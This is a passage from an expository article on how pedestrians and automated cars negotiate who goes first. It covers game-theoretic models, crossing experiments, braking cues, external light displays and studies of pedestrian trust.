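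The presence of human drivers would also discourage pedestrians from taking advantage of automated cars, because a pedestrian who can't tell which kind of car is coming has to treat it as human-driven. Millard-Ball accepts this, and TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study* reports that his prediction depends on pedestrians being able to recognise automated cars, or on few human drivers remaining. He doesn't expect any of the three futures to prevail completely, and thinks the outcome will depend on law and street design as well as technology.

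### When stepping out is safe

The condition about braking room is easier to assess with distances. Camara and Fox, in *Game Theory, Proxemics and Trust for Self-Driving Car Social Navigation*, divide the road in front of a pedestrian into three zones. Close to her is a crash zone, where the car can no longer stop. Far away is an escape zone, where she can get across in time whatever the car does. Between them there may be a trust zone, where she can't get clear in time but the car can still stop if it brakes. The crash zone ends at the car's stopping distance, and the other boundary is

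start of escape zone = speed × (her reaction time + car's width ÷ her walking speed)

Suppose an automated car 1.8 metres wide is travelling at 50 km/h and can brake at 8 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay. Its crash zone ends 16 metres away. If a pedestrian takes half a second to react and then walks at 1.31 metres a second, her escape zone starts at 26 metres. If she steps out when the car is 20 metres away, she depends entirely on its brakes, which will stop it before it reaches her.

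A human driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would need 33 metres to stop. That is more than the 26 metres at which the pedestrian can avoid being hit without the car braking, so there is no trust zone. At 20 metres, the driver would hit her before touching the brake. The automated car's quick reactions therefore make possible a kind of crossing that was too dangerous with a human driver.

At 50 km/h, the trust zone lies between about 1.2 and 1.9 seconds away. Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, cites research in which pedestrians rarely accepted gaps shorter than two seconds in front of human-driven vehicles. If people began to accept such gaps in front of automated cars at town speeds, that would be strong evidence of exploitation. Milder forms, such as dawdling in front of a car that is still some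 way off, would be harder to detect.

### A game with one move

A small game shows what the argument depends on. Suppose the car and the pedestrian each choose once, at the same moment, whether to go or wait. Going first costs nothing, waiting costs 5 seconds, and a collision costs each side the equivalent of 100 seconds. (That is far too low for a real collision, but it keeps the percentages readable.)

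| | Car waits | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | Both lose 5 s | Pedestrian loses 5 s, car loses nothing |
| Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian loses nothing, car loses 5 s | Both lose 100 s |

Game theorists call a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own. This game has three, including one where the car goes and the pedestrian waits, and one where the pedestrian goes and the car waits. These two resemble the opposing customs of different cities, since each persists once everyone expects it.

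In the third equilibrium, called a mixed equilibrium, both sides choose at random. Write d for the cost of waiting, C for the cost of a collision and q for the chance that the car goes. Waiting costs the pedestrian d whatever happens, and going costs her qC on average. She has no reason to prefer either when

q = d/C

which is 5 percent here. The same reasoning applies to the car, so each side's chance of going depends on the other side's costs. Both go, and collide, in 5 percent of 5 percent of meetings, or 0.25 percent. In about 90 percent, both wait.

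If engineers program the car to wait every time and the pedestrian knows it, she should always go, because she loses nothing by going and saves 5 seconds. This is a simple version of Millard-Ball's prediction.

In the game's mixed equilibrium, the pedestrian goes less often when the car's software assigns a greater loss to a collision, so that loss doesn't explain why pedestrians would take advantage of the car. Suppose the loss rises to 1,000,000 seconds for the car and stays at 100 for the pedestrian. The car still goes 5 percent of the time, because that figure depends on the pedestrian's losses, but her chance of going falls from 5 percent to 0.0005 percent. If she went any more often, the car would be better off always waiting, and the equilibrium would break down.

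A car with a collision cost of only 100 seconds, on the other hand, would lose every time if its software always waited. Pedestrians can exploit a car when they know it is committed to waiting. The collision cost matters only indirectly, as the engineers' reason for making that commitment.

The pedestrian also has to be very sure that the car will wait. If a collision is as bad for her as losing 1,000,000 seconds, which is a more realistic figure, going is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to wait is below 5 in a million. If one car in a hundred had a human driver, and one such driver in a hundred failed to brake, the chance would be 100 in a million, twenty times too high. Real pedestrians don't do this calculation, and many take much larger risks. But even a few human drivers are enough to deter a careful person who can't tell the cars apart.

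Fines and fences deter people from crossing by adding a penalty or an obstacle. If the police caught one illegal crossing in a thousand, a fine would have to seem worse than losing 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, to outweigh a 5-second wait. A fine that large seems achievable, although few cities could catch even one crossing in a thousand.

With the original values assigned to waiting and collisions, a car that always yields loses 5 seconds per meeting, the same as in the mixed equilibrium. In the equilibrium, the car loses 4.75 seconds to waiting and the equivalent of 0.25 seconds to collisions, while a car that always yields hits nobody. Taking turns would be better, at an average loss of 2.5 seconds each, but a pedestrian who knows that the car will brake has no reason to respect its turn. On a street so busy that a car that waits for one pedestrian then meets another, always yielding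 loses the car far more than 5 seconds, and in the extreme case the car freezes.

### Sequential Chicken

Real meetings last several seconds, and both sides can watch each other and adjust. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models this as a game called Sequential Chicken. A car and a pedestrian approach the same point, each along its own line of squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They can't stop, swerve or signal, so each learns the other's intentions only from the other's position.

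If the car is y squares from the meeting point and the pedestrian is x squares away, one turn can lead to four new positions:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | (y − 1, x − 1) | (y − 1, x − 2) |
| Car fast | (y − 2, x − 1) | (y − 2, x − 2) |

Each position is the start of another game of the same kind, so one finds its value by working backwards from the end, where one of the two has passed or they have collided. The value of each position is the equilibrium value of a one-move game whose four payoffs are the values of the positions that could follow it.

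A simplified version without the squares shows how this works. Suppose slowing costs 1 second. If only one side slows, the contest is over and the other goes first. If both slow, or neither does, they enter another round, closer together. If they are still level after the last round, they collide and each loses 100 seconds. Write V for what a player expects to lose if the contest continues, and p for the chance that the other side slows. Slowing then costs 1 + pV on average, and keeping speed costs (1 − p)V. These are equal when

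p = ½ − 1/(2V)

and a player's expected loss at the start of the round is (V + 1)/2. Starting from V = 100 and working backwards gives these figures:

| Rounds left | Expected loss if the contest continues | Chance that each side slows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 s | 8% |
| 8 | 1.8 s | 22% |
| 6 | 4.1 s | 38% |
| 4 | 13.4 s | 46% |
| 2 | 50.5 s | 49% |
| 1 | 100 s | 49.5% |

Early on, holding out carries little risk because the other side still has plenty of time to give way. As the two get closer, slowing becomes more attractive, and its probability rises towards one half. The full model has the same pattern. The chance that either both slow or neither does in every one of the ten rounds is small but never zero, and is about 0.4 percent in this version.

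Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal, the best strategies for both the car and the pedestrian must include some chance of letting a collision happen. Camara and Fox write that engineers would have to program the car to hit a pedestrian deliberately on rare occasions. The slight danger would be a credible threat, so some pedestrians would give way.

This conclusion depends heavily on the rule that nobody can stop. In the simplified version, raising the penalty for a collision from 100 seconds to 1,000,000 only cuts the chance of a collision to about 1 in 1,000, because two players who keep making the same choice eventually collide. At that rate, a car that met 100 pedestrians a day would hit one about every ten days. A real car can brake at the last moment, and Soni and Fox (2026) explain in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* that the model leaves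 out complete stops only to ensure that every game ends.

The threat doesn't save the car any time in a single meeting, either. With ten rounds to go, each side expects to lose about 1.1 seconds, whereas a car that slowed at once would lose 1 second. As in the one-move game, the threat is justified only if the car meets many pedestrians in a row.

Camara and Fox call deliberate collisions unethical and propose a milder, more frequent penalty instead. Deterrence depends on both the likelihood and the severity of a penalty, so a common, mild one can work as well as a rare, severe one. In the one-move game, a 50 percent chance of something as unpleasant as losing 10 seconds would deter a pedestrian as much as a 5 percent chance of a collision as bad as losing 100 seconds. Horns and water jets are possible penalties, but Camara and Fox chose to study the discomfort of closeness. The anthropologist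 Edward Hall defined a personal zone between 0.45 and 1.2 metres from the body, and people feel uneasy when others intrude on it.

Threatening people even this mildly raises a moral question. It is also difficult in practice, because a car that deliberately comes within 1.2 metres of someone has little room for error. On the figures in the previous section, a car should be travelling at 13 km/h or less when it passes a pedestrian 1 metre from its path, so the method suits a delivery robot or a slow shuttle better than a car at town speeds.

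### When one side has more to lose

A real collision harms the pedestrian far more than the car. The 2022 review *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* reports that when the model takes this into account, the weaker side yields more often. It adds that buying a heavy vehicle could be rational for drivers in a hurry, since others will get out of the way. In Soni and Fox's account, the stronger side instead becomes less likely to yield, and the weaker side's behaviour stays the same.

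Neither description matches the mixed equilibrium of the one-move game. Suppose the pedestrian loses 1,000,000 seconds in a collision and the car loses 100. Her chance of waiting stays at 95 percent, since it depends on the car's losses, so Soni and Fox are right about her. But the car's chance of waiting rises from 95 percent to 99.9995 percent, when they say it should fall. The weaker side therefore yields slightly less often than the stronger one, which contradicts the review. The simplified version with ten rounds gives the same result, because each side's chance of slowing again depends only on what the other side stands to lose.

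The most likely explanation is that the published results rest on a different equilibrium. If neither side knows what the other will do, the pedestrian should wait whenever the chance of the car going is above 5 in a million, while the car should wait only if the chance of her going is above 5 percent. So for a wide range of guesses about what the other will do, she waits and the car goes. Once both expect this, neither has a reason to change. Fox and colleagues use their own rule for choosing among equilibria, which may lead to this outcome when the players are unequal. The review's description is certainly closer to what happens on most streets, but it doesn't follow from players choosing at random.

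### Playing the game with people

In *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how much people playing Sequential Chicken care about collisions. Eight pairs of people played on a board with crossing tracks. On each turn, both players secretly picked a card with a 1 or a 2, then revealed it and moved. After three ordinary games, they played three more for chocolates, with two for whoever crossed first, one for the other player and none for either if they collided. Collisions were more frequent in the games for chocolates. In both versions, the players' moves were best fitted by assuming that they cared almost nothing about collisions compared with time, probably because people treated the game as a contest to win.

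Later experiments gave very different values. According to the 2022 review, pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory behaved as if a collision were as bad as losing about 3 seconds. People facing an approaching car in virtual reality behaved as if it were as bad as losing a nearly infinite amount of time. Soni and Fox cite the same virtual-reality work but say that the fitted values were consistently lower than in real life, which is hard to reconcile with the review. The values seem to reflect how frightening the set-up was more than any fixed preference.

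Soni and Fox published the first test with a real automated vehicle in April 2026. Each of 27 volunteers made 20 crossings in front of a small one-passenger vehicle that travelled at no more than 0.2 metres a second. The volunteers took small steps on a tiled floor to match its slow speed. A passenger held down a switch and could stop the vehicle instantly by letting go. Under the printed instructions, if the passenger stopped the vehicle this way, the volunteer would count as "dead" and the crossing would fail.

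The vehicle's software played Sequential Chicken. Every half second it checked whether the vehicle and the pedestrian were on course to meet. If they were, it chose full or half speed at random, using the probabilities the model gives when a collision counts as badly as a 100-second delay. The researchers recorded 5,773 data points, of which 572 were conflicts. Pedestrians immediately slowed in 26 percent of the conflicts and won 57 percent of them, while the vehicle won 43 percent.

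The 57 percent figure is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing, closer if the pedestrian had won and farther away if she had lost. This produced many close contests, but it also pushed the results towards an even split.

Four metres from the meeting point, almost nobody had slowed down to yield, but by the time they reached it almost everybody had, unless the vehicle had yielded first. The model reproduced this rise in yielding well with a collision cost of 3 seconds. Within the last metre, however, it predicted that people would yield about half the time, when nearly all of them did.

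A pedestrian could plausibly consider being nudged by something so slow about as bad as losing three seconds. A vehicle of the same weight at 50 km/h would have nearly 5,000 times the kinetic energy. Soni and Fox also suggest that the three-second figure may partly reflect discomfort at being close to the vehicle, but the experiment can't separate this from fear of contact, because the model treats closeness and contact as the same event.

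The experiment had no condition in which the vehicle always yielded, so it offers only indirect evidence about exploitation, and that evidence is mixed. The passenger made three emergency stops, and the people involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger's reactions and would have been less aggressive if nobody had been there to stop the vehicle. But everyone had read about this safeguard, and there were only three such stops in about 540 crossings. Losing the crossing may have been enough to deter the others.

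The other hint is that the software treated a collision as equal to 100 seconds of delay, while the value fitted to the pedestrians' behaviour was only 3 seconds. In the simplified game, a pedestrian who used the 3-second value and faced a vehicle that yielded as if the value were 100 would do best never to slow down, but the volunteers often slowed. Perhaps 20 crossings were too few for them to learn how readily the vehicle yielded, or perhaps people take less advantage of a yielding vehicle than the theory predicts. The 3-second value also may not be right for the pedestrians, because the fit assumed that both sides used the same values.

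### What people expect of automated cars

Millard-Ball's prediction depends on pedestrians feeling safer around automated cars. Before a trial of driverless pods in Greenwich, London, Hulse asked 267 people who lived or worked there to rate various road users' risk of becoming a casualty. They rated the risk to pedestrians about the same around automated vehicles as around human-driven ones, and thought automation would increase the risk only for passengers. However, an earlier British survey by Hulse and colleagues (2018) found that people expected pedestrians to be safer around automated vehicles.

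Neither result is strong evidence of what people would do after a year of using such streets, because someone who has never encountered an automated car can't yet have learned that it always stops. The 2022 review cites a questionnaire by Deb and colleagues (2017) as a sign that pedestrians may take advantage, but the respondents faced no risk and saved no time by answering as they did.

### Simulated encounters

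Simulations come closer to real behaviour. In a Dutch virtual-reality study by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues (2019), which Hulse summarises, most participants refused a four-second gap in front of an automated vehicle, while more than half accepted it in front of a human-driven one. Pedestrians taking advantage of the automated vehicle would have done the opposite, but the type of vehicle had no reliable effect in the statistical analysis.

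In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched recordings of real traffic in six American cities for encounters in which a vehicle and a pedestrian stayed less than five seconds from a collision for at least a second. They found 411 with the automated car that collected the data and 2,404 with other vehicles. They trained one computer model of a pedestrian on each set, then used the models to simulate many more encounters. The simulated pedestrians reacted faster to the automated car, crossed more slowly in front of it and yielded to it more often.

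This is some evidence against exploitation, but it is indirect. The higher yielding rate comes from encounters that the models generated, and the models may exaggerate differences in the recordings. The selection also left out anyone who waited on the pavement well clear of traffic. The "automated" label meant only that the vehicle was the data-collection car, which had conspicuous sensors on its roof. Pedestrians may have been wary of a strange-looking test car, and few can have encountered it often enough to learn how it drives.

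### Behaviour on real streets

Street design can change who gives way, even without automation. Hulse cites video from a New Zealand street rebuilt as a shared space, with little separation between people and vehicles. Before the change, drivers went first in 91 percent of encounters. In the two years afterwards, pedestrians went first in 52 and then 53 percent, well short of dominance. This supports Millard-Ball's view that street design can overturn a custom, but it doesn't test his argument about cars that always yield, because the drivers were human and could still have hit someone.

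Over five winter weeks in Greenwich, Hulse's team recorded 66 people crossing in front of or behind a pod at an unmarked junction. The pods travelled at about 15 km/h, had "driverless" written on the side and carried a steward who could take over in a critical situation. Of these people, 89 percent did not wait for the pod to pass, and most crossed in front of it. In two earlier studies of human-driven vehicles at unmarked crossing points, between 60 and 65 percent did not wait.

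The pods' low speed may explain this result, although the result also appears to fit Millard-Ball's prediction. The pods travelled at 15 km/h, slower than most cars, and people have less reason to wait for something slow. Hulse's team counted a gap of 10 metres or less as unsafe, and most people accepted one. But a pod takes 2.4 seconds to travel 10 metres, and by Camara and Fox's formula, a pedestrian needs only about 7.5 metres to get clear without relying on the pod to brake. Many of these people probably judged correctly that they had time. Observing a human-driven vehicle at the same speed and place would have helped to show whether people were taking advantage of the pods.

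Hulse concludes that people were not taking undue risks. Those who crossed tended to start boldly and then lose some confidence. The team also watched 264 encounters in which a pod met or overtook someone in the shared lane, and people readily gave way. Pedestrians may feel more exposed when a pod comes up behind them than when they can watch it approach from the side. Hulse also describes a small German study by Löcken and colleagues (2019) in which some people moved onto the grass to let an automated vehicle pass and others refused to move when one came up behind them.

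The strongest report of exploitation comes from automated minibuses that ran for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Citing a study by Madigan and colleagues that was still in preparation, Camara and colleagues wrote in 2018 that pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of the minibus once local people learned that it stopped for any obstacle. Some pedestrians did it for fun while the commuters on board waited. This fits the prediction closely, since the vehicles did stop for everything and people had time to find out.

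Soni and Fox cite Madigan and colleagues' 2019 analysis of the videos for the claim that pedestrians quickly learn to push in front. Hulse summarises the analysis more modestly, saying that the videos gave no evidence that other road users would stop or change course to give the minibuses priority. The analysis combined people crossing the road with people passing along it, and included some marked crossing points, where pedestrians may have been entitled to go first. Refusing to give way to a minibus is also different from learning to exploit it. Showing that people learned to do so would require comparing how often they pushed in during the first and last weeks, and neither Camara and colleagues nor Hulse reports such a comparison.

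## How a car shows that it will give way, and whether people trust it

Most people crossing a street only want to know whether the approaching car will stop for them. Human drivers can nod or wave, but they seldom do. *Using an automated vehicle's lateral deviation to communicate vehicle intent* (Sripada, 2020) cites a 2017 field study in which no driver gestured to a pedestrian at a crosswalk and only 4 percent of pedestrians gestured to drivers. In another study, 84 percent of pedestrians tried to make eye contact with the driver, but the vehicle's movement seems to matter more. An automated car has no driver to look at, so pedestrians have to rely on its motion and any lights or symbols on its exterior.

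### What braking shows

Braking is the most obvious sign that a car is giving way, but a pedestrian has to judge it against the car's speed and distance. The car will stop before it reaches her only if it brakes at least this hard:

braking needed = speed² ÷ (2 × distance left)

A car travelling at 50 km/h, 60 metres from a pedestrian, can stop in time by braking gently at 1.6 m/s². At 30 metres it needs 3.2 m/s², and at 15 metres it needs 6.4 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. The same light braking that is enough to stop the car from 60 metres away is therefore not enough from 30 metres, unless the car then brakes harder.

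People are not good at seeing braking directly. According to research that Sripada reviews, they probably compare the car's speed at successive moments, and a distant car looks much the same whether it is slowing or not. If a car 60 metres away at 50 km/h brakes at 2 m/s² for one second, it then looks about 2 percent smaller than it would have at a steady speed. If the same car is 28 metres away and brakes at 4 m/s², the difference after one second is 12 percent.

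The experiments in Sripada's review fit this. Ackermann and colleagues (2019) found that people noticed braking most quickly when the car was moving slowly and began braking hard only two to three seconds before it would have reached them. In another study, most people could tell that a nearby car was slowing from 15 km/h, but not that a more distant one was slowing from 40 km/h.

People are reluctant to cross in front of a car that brakes late and hard. Risto and colleagues (2017) watched real encounters and found that people were comfortable crossing when drivers slowed early, lost a lot of speed and stopped well short of the crosswalk. Late braking also leaves less margin if the road is wet or the software has misjudged something. A possible compromise is to brake early and firmly. Dietrich and colleagues (2019) found that people started to cross sooner when a car did this. They also tried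 exaggerating the dip of the car's nose under braking, but this had little effect and participants disliked it.

### Waiting until the car has almost stopped

Many researchers model the decision to cross as a process of accumulating evidence. In the basic model, described in the review *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the pedestrian takes in noisy visual evidence and steps out when the accumulated evidence reaches a threshold. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), which covers such models in traffic generally, cites versions for drivers deciding whether to brake at a yellow light.

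As an example with invented numbers, suppose a pedestrian steps out once she has 10 units of evidence that it is safe. A distant car that has just started to brake supplies 1 unit a second, and a car that has almost stopped supplies 10 a second. After four seconds of early braking she has only 4 units, but she gains the other 6 in 0.6 seconds once the car has almost stopped. Noise makes some people go earlier and others later, but many will go at about the moment the car stops.

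Gustav Markkula's group found this pattern in an experiment described in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*. Sixty people stood in a room-sized virtual-reality simulator and decided whether and when to cross between approaching vehicles, over 7,200 trials. One cluster of people crossed well before the vehicle arrived. When the vehicle was yielding, a second cluster crossed as its speed approached zero. The group tested many combinations of psychological assumptions. Only models in which people accumulate evidence, and combine each noisy glance with what they already believed about the car's motion, predicted both clusters.

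In *Not all explicit cues help communicate*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured the delay more directly. They showed 60 young adults videos of a car approaching at 50 km/h on a two-lane road with no crosswalk, and asked them to press a key when they felt safe to cross. Each person watched 50 videos. In half of the 3,000 trials, the car started braking after 3 seconds, when it was 39 metres away, and stopped after 8 seconds, 4 metres short of the pedestrian. More than 90 percent of participants who faced a yielding car crossed in front of it only when it had stopped or nearly stopped.

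In these videos, yielding delayed the pedestrian. Participants pressed the key to show that they would start crossing after 8.4 seconds on average when the car yielded, and after 7.5 seconds when it drove past.

Part of the reason is that a car braking evenly to a stop takes twice as long to cover the distance as it would at its original speed, because its average speed is half as high. If a car 64 metres from the woman at the kerb drives on at 50 km/h, it reaches her in 4.6 seconds. If it brakes evenly from that point and stops 4 metres short of her, it takes 8.6 seconds. She gains time only if she recognises early that the car is giving way and steps out in the first few seconds. If she waits until it has stopped, she loses about 4 seconds compared with letting it drive past, and the car loses more.

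This calculation assumes that the road behind the car is empty, as it was in Lyu and colleagues' videos. In steady traffic, a pedestrian may otherwise have to wait for ten more cars, so even a slow, hard-to-read yield helps her. The case for driving on is strongest when a single car is on a quiet street and she can already see the next gap. The participants also sat at a screen, risked nothing and were all between 18 and 27. Older people on a real kerb might well wait longer.

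### Fast and slow yielding

If pedestrians wait for clear evidence that a car will yield, they should cross sooner when it brakes hard than when it brakes gently. *Gentlemen on the Road* (Lee, Rhee and colleagues, 2020) tested this in Seoul with 37 people, who walked across a virtual zebra crossing while automated vehicles of three sizes approached at up to 19 km/h. Fast-yielding vehicles braked twice as hard as slow-yielding ones, and a third group did not yield.

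| Average time to finish crossing | No yield | Slow yield | Fast yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | 10.6 s | 9.7 s | 8.5 s |
| Medium vehicle | 9.6 s | 9.1 s | 9.0 s |
| Small vehicle | 10.0 s | 8.9 s | 8.4 s |

People finished crossing sooner with fast-yielding vehicles of every size, but the difference for medium vehicles was only a tenth of a second. Crossing times varied widely, with standard deviations from 2.8 to 5.65 seconds, so the averages are only suggestive. The interviews afterwards are more helpful. Participants said that when a vehicle stopped slowly, they needed longer to work out whether it was stopping for them and whether it was safe to cross.

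A virtual-reality experiment with 15 people in Spain and 15 in Australia seems to favour gentle braking instead, but the gently braking car was also slower, which may explain the result just as much. *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues, 2024) found that people stepped into the lane with the car farther away when it approached at 18 km/h and braked at 1.8 m/s² than when it approached at 30 km/h and braked at 5 m/s². Participants turned to face the road when the car was 30 metres away. Someone who took two seconds to decide would have had about 20 metres left with the slower car and 13 with the faster one, even if neither had started braking.

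A third car in the experiment approached at 30 km/h and braked at 1.8 m/s², the same gentle rate as the car that yielded. At that speed the braking was too weak, so the car rolled over the crosswalk before it stopped. Anyone who took gentle braking as a sign of yielding would have stepped in front of it.

The two experiments are easier to reconcile if pedestrians care most about how soon a car is obviously slow. Lee and colleagues' fast-yielding vehicles soon slowed to a crawl, and Martín Serrano and colleagues' gentle car was slow from the start. An automated car could aim for the same effect by losing most of its speed early, while it is still far enough away to avoid braking sharply.

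Participants also tended to cross when the virtual pedestrians at the crosswalk did, whether those pedestrians were cautious or reckless. The Spanish participants were bolder than the Sydney group and sometimes followed reckless companions in front of the car that didn't yield. Cautious companions raised participants' confidence more than gentle braking did. The national comparison is weak evidence about Spain and Australia, because the groups were tiny and used different headsets, and 60 percent of the Sydney group were of Asian origin. Still, it casts doubt on whether pedestrians everywhere will interpret the same braking pattern in the same way.

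### Where the car stops, and how it moves before and after

A car that stops farther back shows more clearly that it is waiting. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people start to cross earlier when a yielding car approaches more slowly and stops farther from the crosswalk. The longer gap also gives the software room to correct a mistake, so stopping farther back is more cautious as well as clearer.

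A car could also signal whether it will yield by its position in its lane. When researchers asked drivers to show a pedestrian, by their driving alone, that they would not stop, the drivers moved about half a metre away from the pedestrian within the lane. Sripada tested whether an automated car could use sideways movement as a signal. In an online experiment, 638 people, after exclusions, watched videos of a car approaching at 40 km/h and held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. The car shifted sideways by 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 metres. For some participants, a shift towards them meant that the car would yield, while for others a shift away meant that it would.

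A shift that signalled yielding made people more willing to cross under both codes, whether or not the instructions had mentioned it. This suggests that people can learn such a signal quickly, but also that neither direction has an obvious meaning. If one manufacturer's cars moved towards the kerb to yield and another's moved away, a pedestrian who had learned the first code would misread the second.

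Creeping forward is probably the hardest movement to interpret. A car rolling at walking pace towards a crossing may be finishing its stop, getting a view past a parked van, or about to take its turn. Lee and colleagues' vehicles slowed to 1.1 metres a second and came within half a metre of the pedestrian before stopping. With the braking and delay assumed earlier for a planner (4 m/s² after 0.3 seconds), a car at that speed can stop in half a metre. Creeping therefore carries little risk of hitting anyone, but the pedestrian can't tell who is supposed to go first. It is more useful after a standoff, when the car has waited for someone who isn't crossing and needs to show that it is about to leave. Even then it should probably start from well back, so that the person has time to object.

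### What external displays add

Engineers have proposed external displays, often called external human–machine interfaces (eHMIs), to show what a car is about to do before its motion makes this clear. A 2020 review by Dey and colleagues covered more than 70 academic designs, including lights, text and symbols. Researchers have not agreed on which design is best.

A good display can save some of the time that pedestrians spend waiting for evidence that a car will yield. Lyu and colleagues put a moving pedestrian symbol on the front of some yielding cars, and participants decided to cross after 7.5 seconds on average, compared with 8.6 without the symbol. They typically went half a second before the car stopped if it had the symbol, and about half a second after if it didn't. They also rated the car's message as clearer with the symbol, giving it 8.7 out of 9, compared with 7.1 to 7.5 for cars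 without it. Saving a second at each crossing benefits the passengers as well as the pedestrian.

Other additions did not help. A written label identifying the car as self-driving and a prominent roof sensor drew more looks from participants but did not change when they crossed. A flashing car symbol was meant to show that a car would not yield. Participants rated cars with this symbol as clearer too, but slightly more participants crossed in front of these cars.

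In the same experiment, though, whether the car yielded mattered far more than how it looked. Similarly, *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* reports that when a car kept a constant speed, the time left before it arrived affected crossing decisions more than the size, pattern or speed of its lights did. Displays seem most useful in the few seconds when the car has started to yield but its braking is still hard to see.

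The most disputed displays tell the pedestrian what to do, with a word such as "WALK" or a green walking figure. People already know these from traffic lights, and a symbol they understand at once has an advantage on a busy street. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, chose a green person and a yellow hand for their experiment because that pair had done best in an online comparison with 200 people.

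The objection to a green figure is that the car controls only its own movement. It cannot guarantee that the driver in the next lane has seen the pedestrian, yet the figure may lead the pedestrian to think that somebody has checked. A display that announces only that the car is stopping avoids this problem. Neither kind shows whom the message is for, so either can mislead someone even when it works correctly. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, point out that a car may signal to one pedestrian while another also sees the light, or may be signalling that it will stop at a crossing farther down the road.

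### When the display and the motion disagree

Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested 60 people in a walk-in simulator at the University of Leeds. Each person met an automated car 50 times as it came round a corner at 48 km/h. The car sometimes yielded, and most of the times it did, a pulsing band of white light came on. The light came on a second before the car started braking for one group and a second after for the other. The researchers left out seven people who had often walked in front of cars that weren't stopping.

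On the 37th encounter, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going. Of the 53 remaining participants, 19 were on the road as it passed, and some of them walked straight into its path. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the car at about 2 out of 10.

The light came on less than three seconds before the car arrived, which left pedestrians little time to check it against the car's motion. After one second, a car braking to stop 3 metres short would have looked only about 5 percent smaller than one that kept a constant speed. A pedestrian who waited long enough to be sure would have lost much of the time the display was supposed to save.

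It is less clear that these people trusted the light too much. The consent form had told them that the light meant the car was yielding, and all 18 signals they had seen in the main trials were truthful, so it was reasonable to rely on it. No group saw the false signal first, so the experiment can't show how much of their reliance came from the instructions and how much from repeated good experience. On a street, without instructions, people might ignore such a light altogether.

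After one false light, participants' trust recovered quickly, but they entered the road later in the encounters that followed. When the light was false again on the 50th encounter, none of the 28 people used to an early light were on the road, compared with 5 of the 25 used to a late one. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the early light to be more dangerous. They suggest that it gave people time to wait and check, a habit that people used to the late light had less chance to learn.

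Holländer and colleagues also found a sharp fall and quick recovery in trust, in a smaller experiment with 18 people. For half of them, the display was wrong once, in the ninth of twelve virtual encounters. The car either showed a green person and drove on, or showed a yellow hand and stopped. Only four or five people can have met the first, dangerous version, and nobody was hit. When the car showed a yellow hand and stopped, people waited unnecessarily. Perhaps the most worrying result is that trust was very high from the first encounter, before people had seen the car do anything to justify it.

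### Whether pedestrians trust the car

Pedestrians tend to trust a car more when it slows early and behaves predictably. The experiments don't show that stopping for everyone would increase their trust further. More trust is useful only if the car is reliable enough to justify it.

The best-known evidence comes from a University of Michigan study, *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues, 2019). Thirty people, nearly all students, wore virtual-reality headsets and walked on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. Their task, carrying three balls across a two-lane street one at a time, hid the researchers' interest in how they crossed. They did this with three styles of automated driving, at a crosswalk with a signal and at one without, and rated their trust after each condition.

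| | Defensive | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the car reacts | 50 m | 30 m | 10 m |
| If someone is waiting to cross | Slows to 14 km/h | Slows to 25 km/h | Stays at 56 km/h |
| If someone is in its lane | Stops 3 m away | Stops 2 m away | Stops 1 m away |
| How aggressive it seemed, out of 7 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

People trusted a car less when they thought it was driving aggressively. A traffic signal raised trust and made the driving style matter much less, presumably because people expected any automated car to obey a red light. The published estimates of how much aggressive driving reduced trust differ several-fold, so the size of that effect is uncertain. The analysis also relied on participants' own ratings of how aggressive the car was, and people who distrusted it for some other reason may have rated it as more aggressive.

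When there was no signal, none of these cars stopped for someone waiting at the kerb. The defensive car slowed down but would have driven past if the person had stayed there. Like the second car at the zebra crossing, it was cautious without being courteous, and people found it the least aggressive. The Michigan experiment is therefore good evidence that visible caution reassures pedestrians, but it did not test unconditional yielding.

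Some of the distrust was well founded, and participants who kept clear of the aggressive car judged it correctly. Jayaraman and colleagues say that the cars always stopped for someone on the road, but the aggressive car reacted only at 10 metres. At 56 km/h it would need about 15 metres to stop, even braking at 8 m/s², the limit they set for that style.

### Hesitant and erratic yielding

A car that brakes, speeds up and brakes again might lose people's trust even if it never comes close to hitting them. This follows from Jayaraman and colleagues' theory that pedestrians trust a car less when they have less information about what it will do. Their experiment can't confirm it, however, because the aggressive car was late, fast and harsh as well as hard to predict.

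The evidence for this effect is mostly indirect. Lee and colleagues' participants were unsure what slowly stopping vehicles were doing. Varga and colleagues' predictive controller, which sometimes kept adjusting its speed while people hesitated, was less popular than the simple rules. But people may have preferred the simple rules for other reasons, and they can dislike a car's behaviour without distrusting it.

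A proper test would compare two cars with the same approach speed, stopping place and closest distance to the pedestrian, one braking smoothly and the other jerkily. None of these experiments did that. The jerky car seems very likely to be harder for pedestrians to interpret and to waste more time. People might also come to distrust the smooth car because the two look the same from outside. That possibility matters more for a large fleet, but it is harder to predict.

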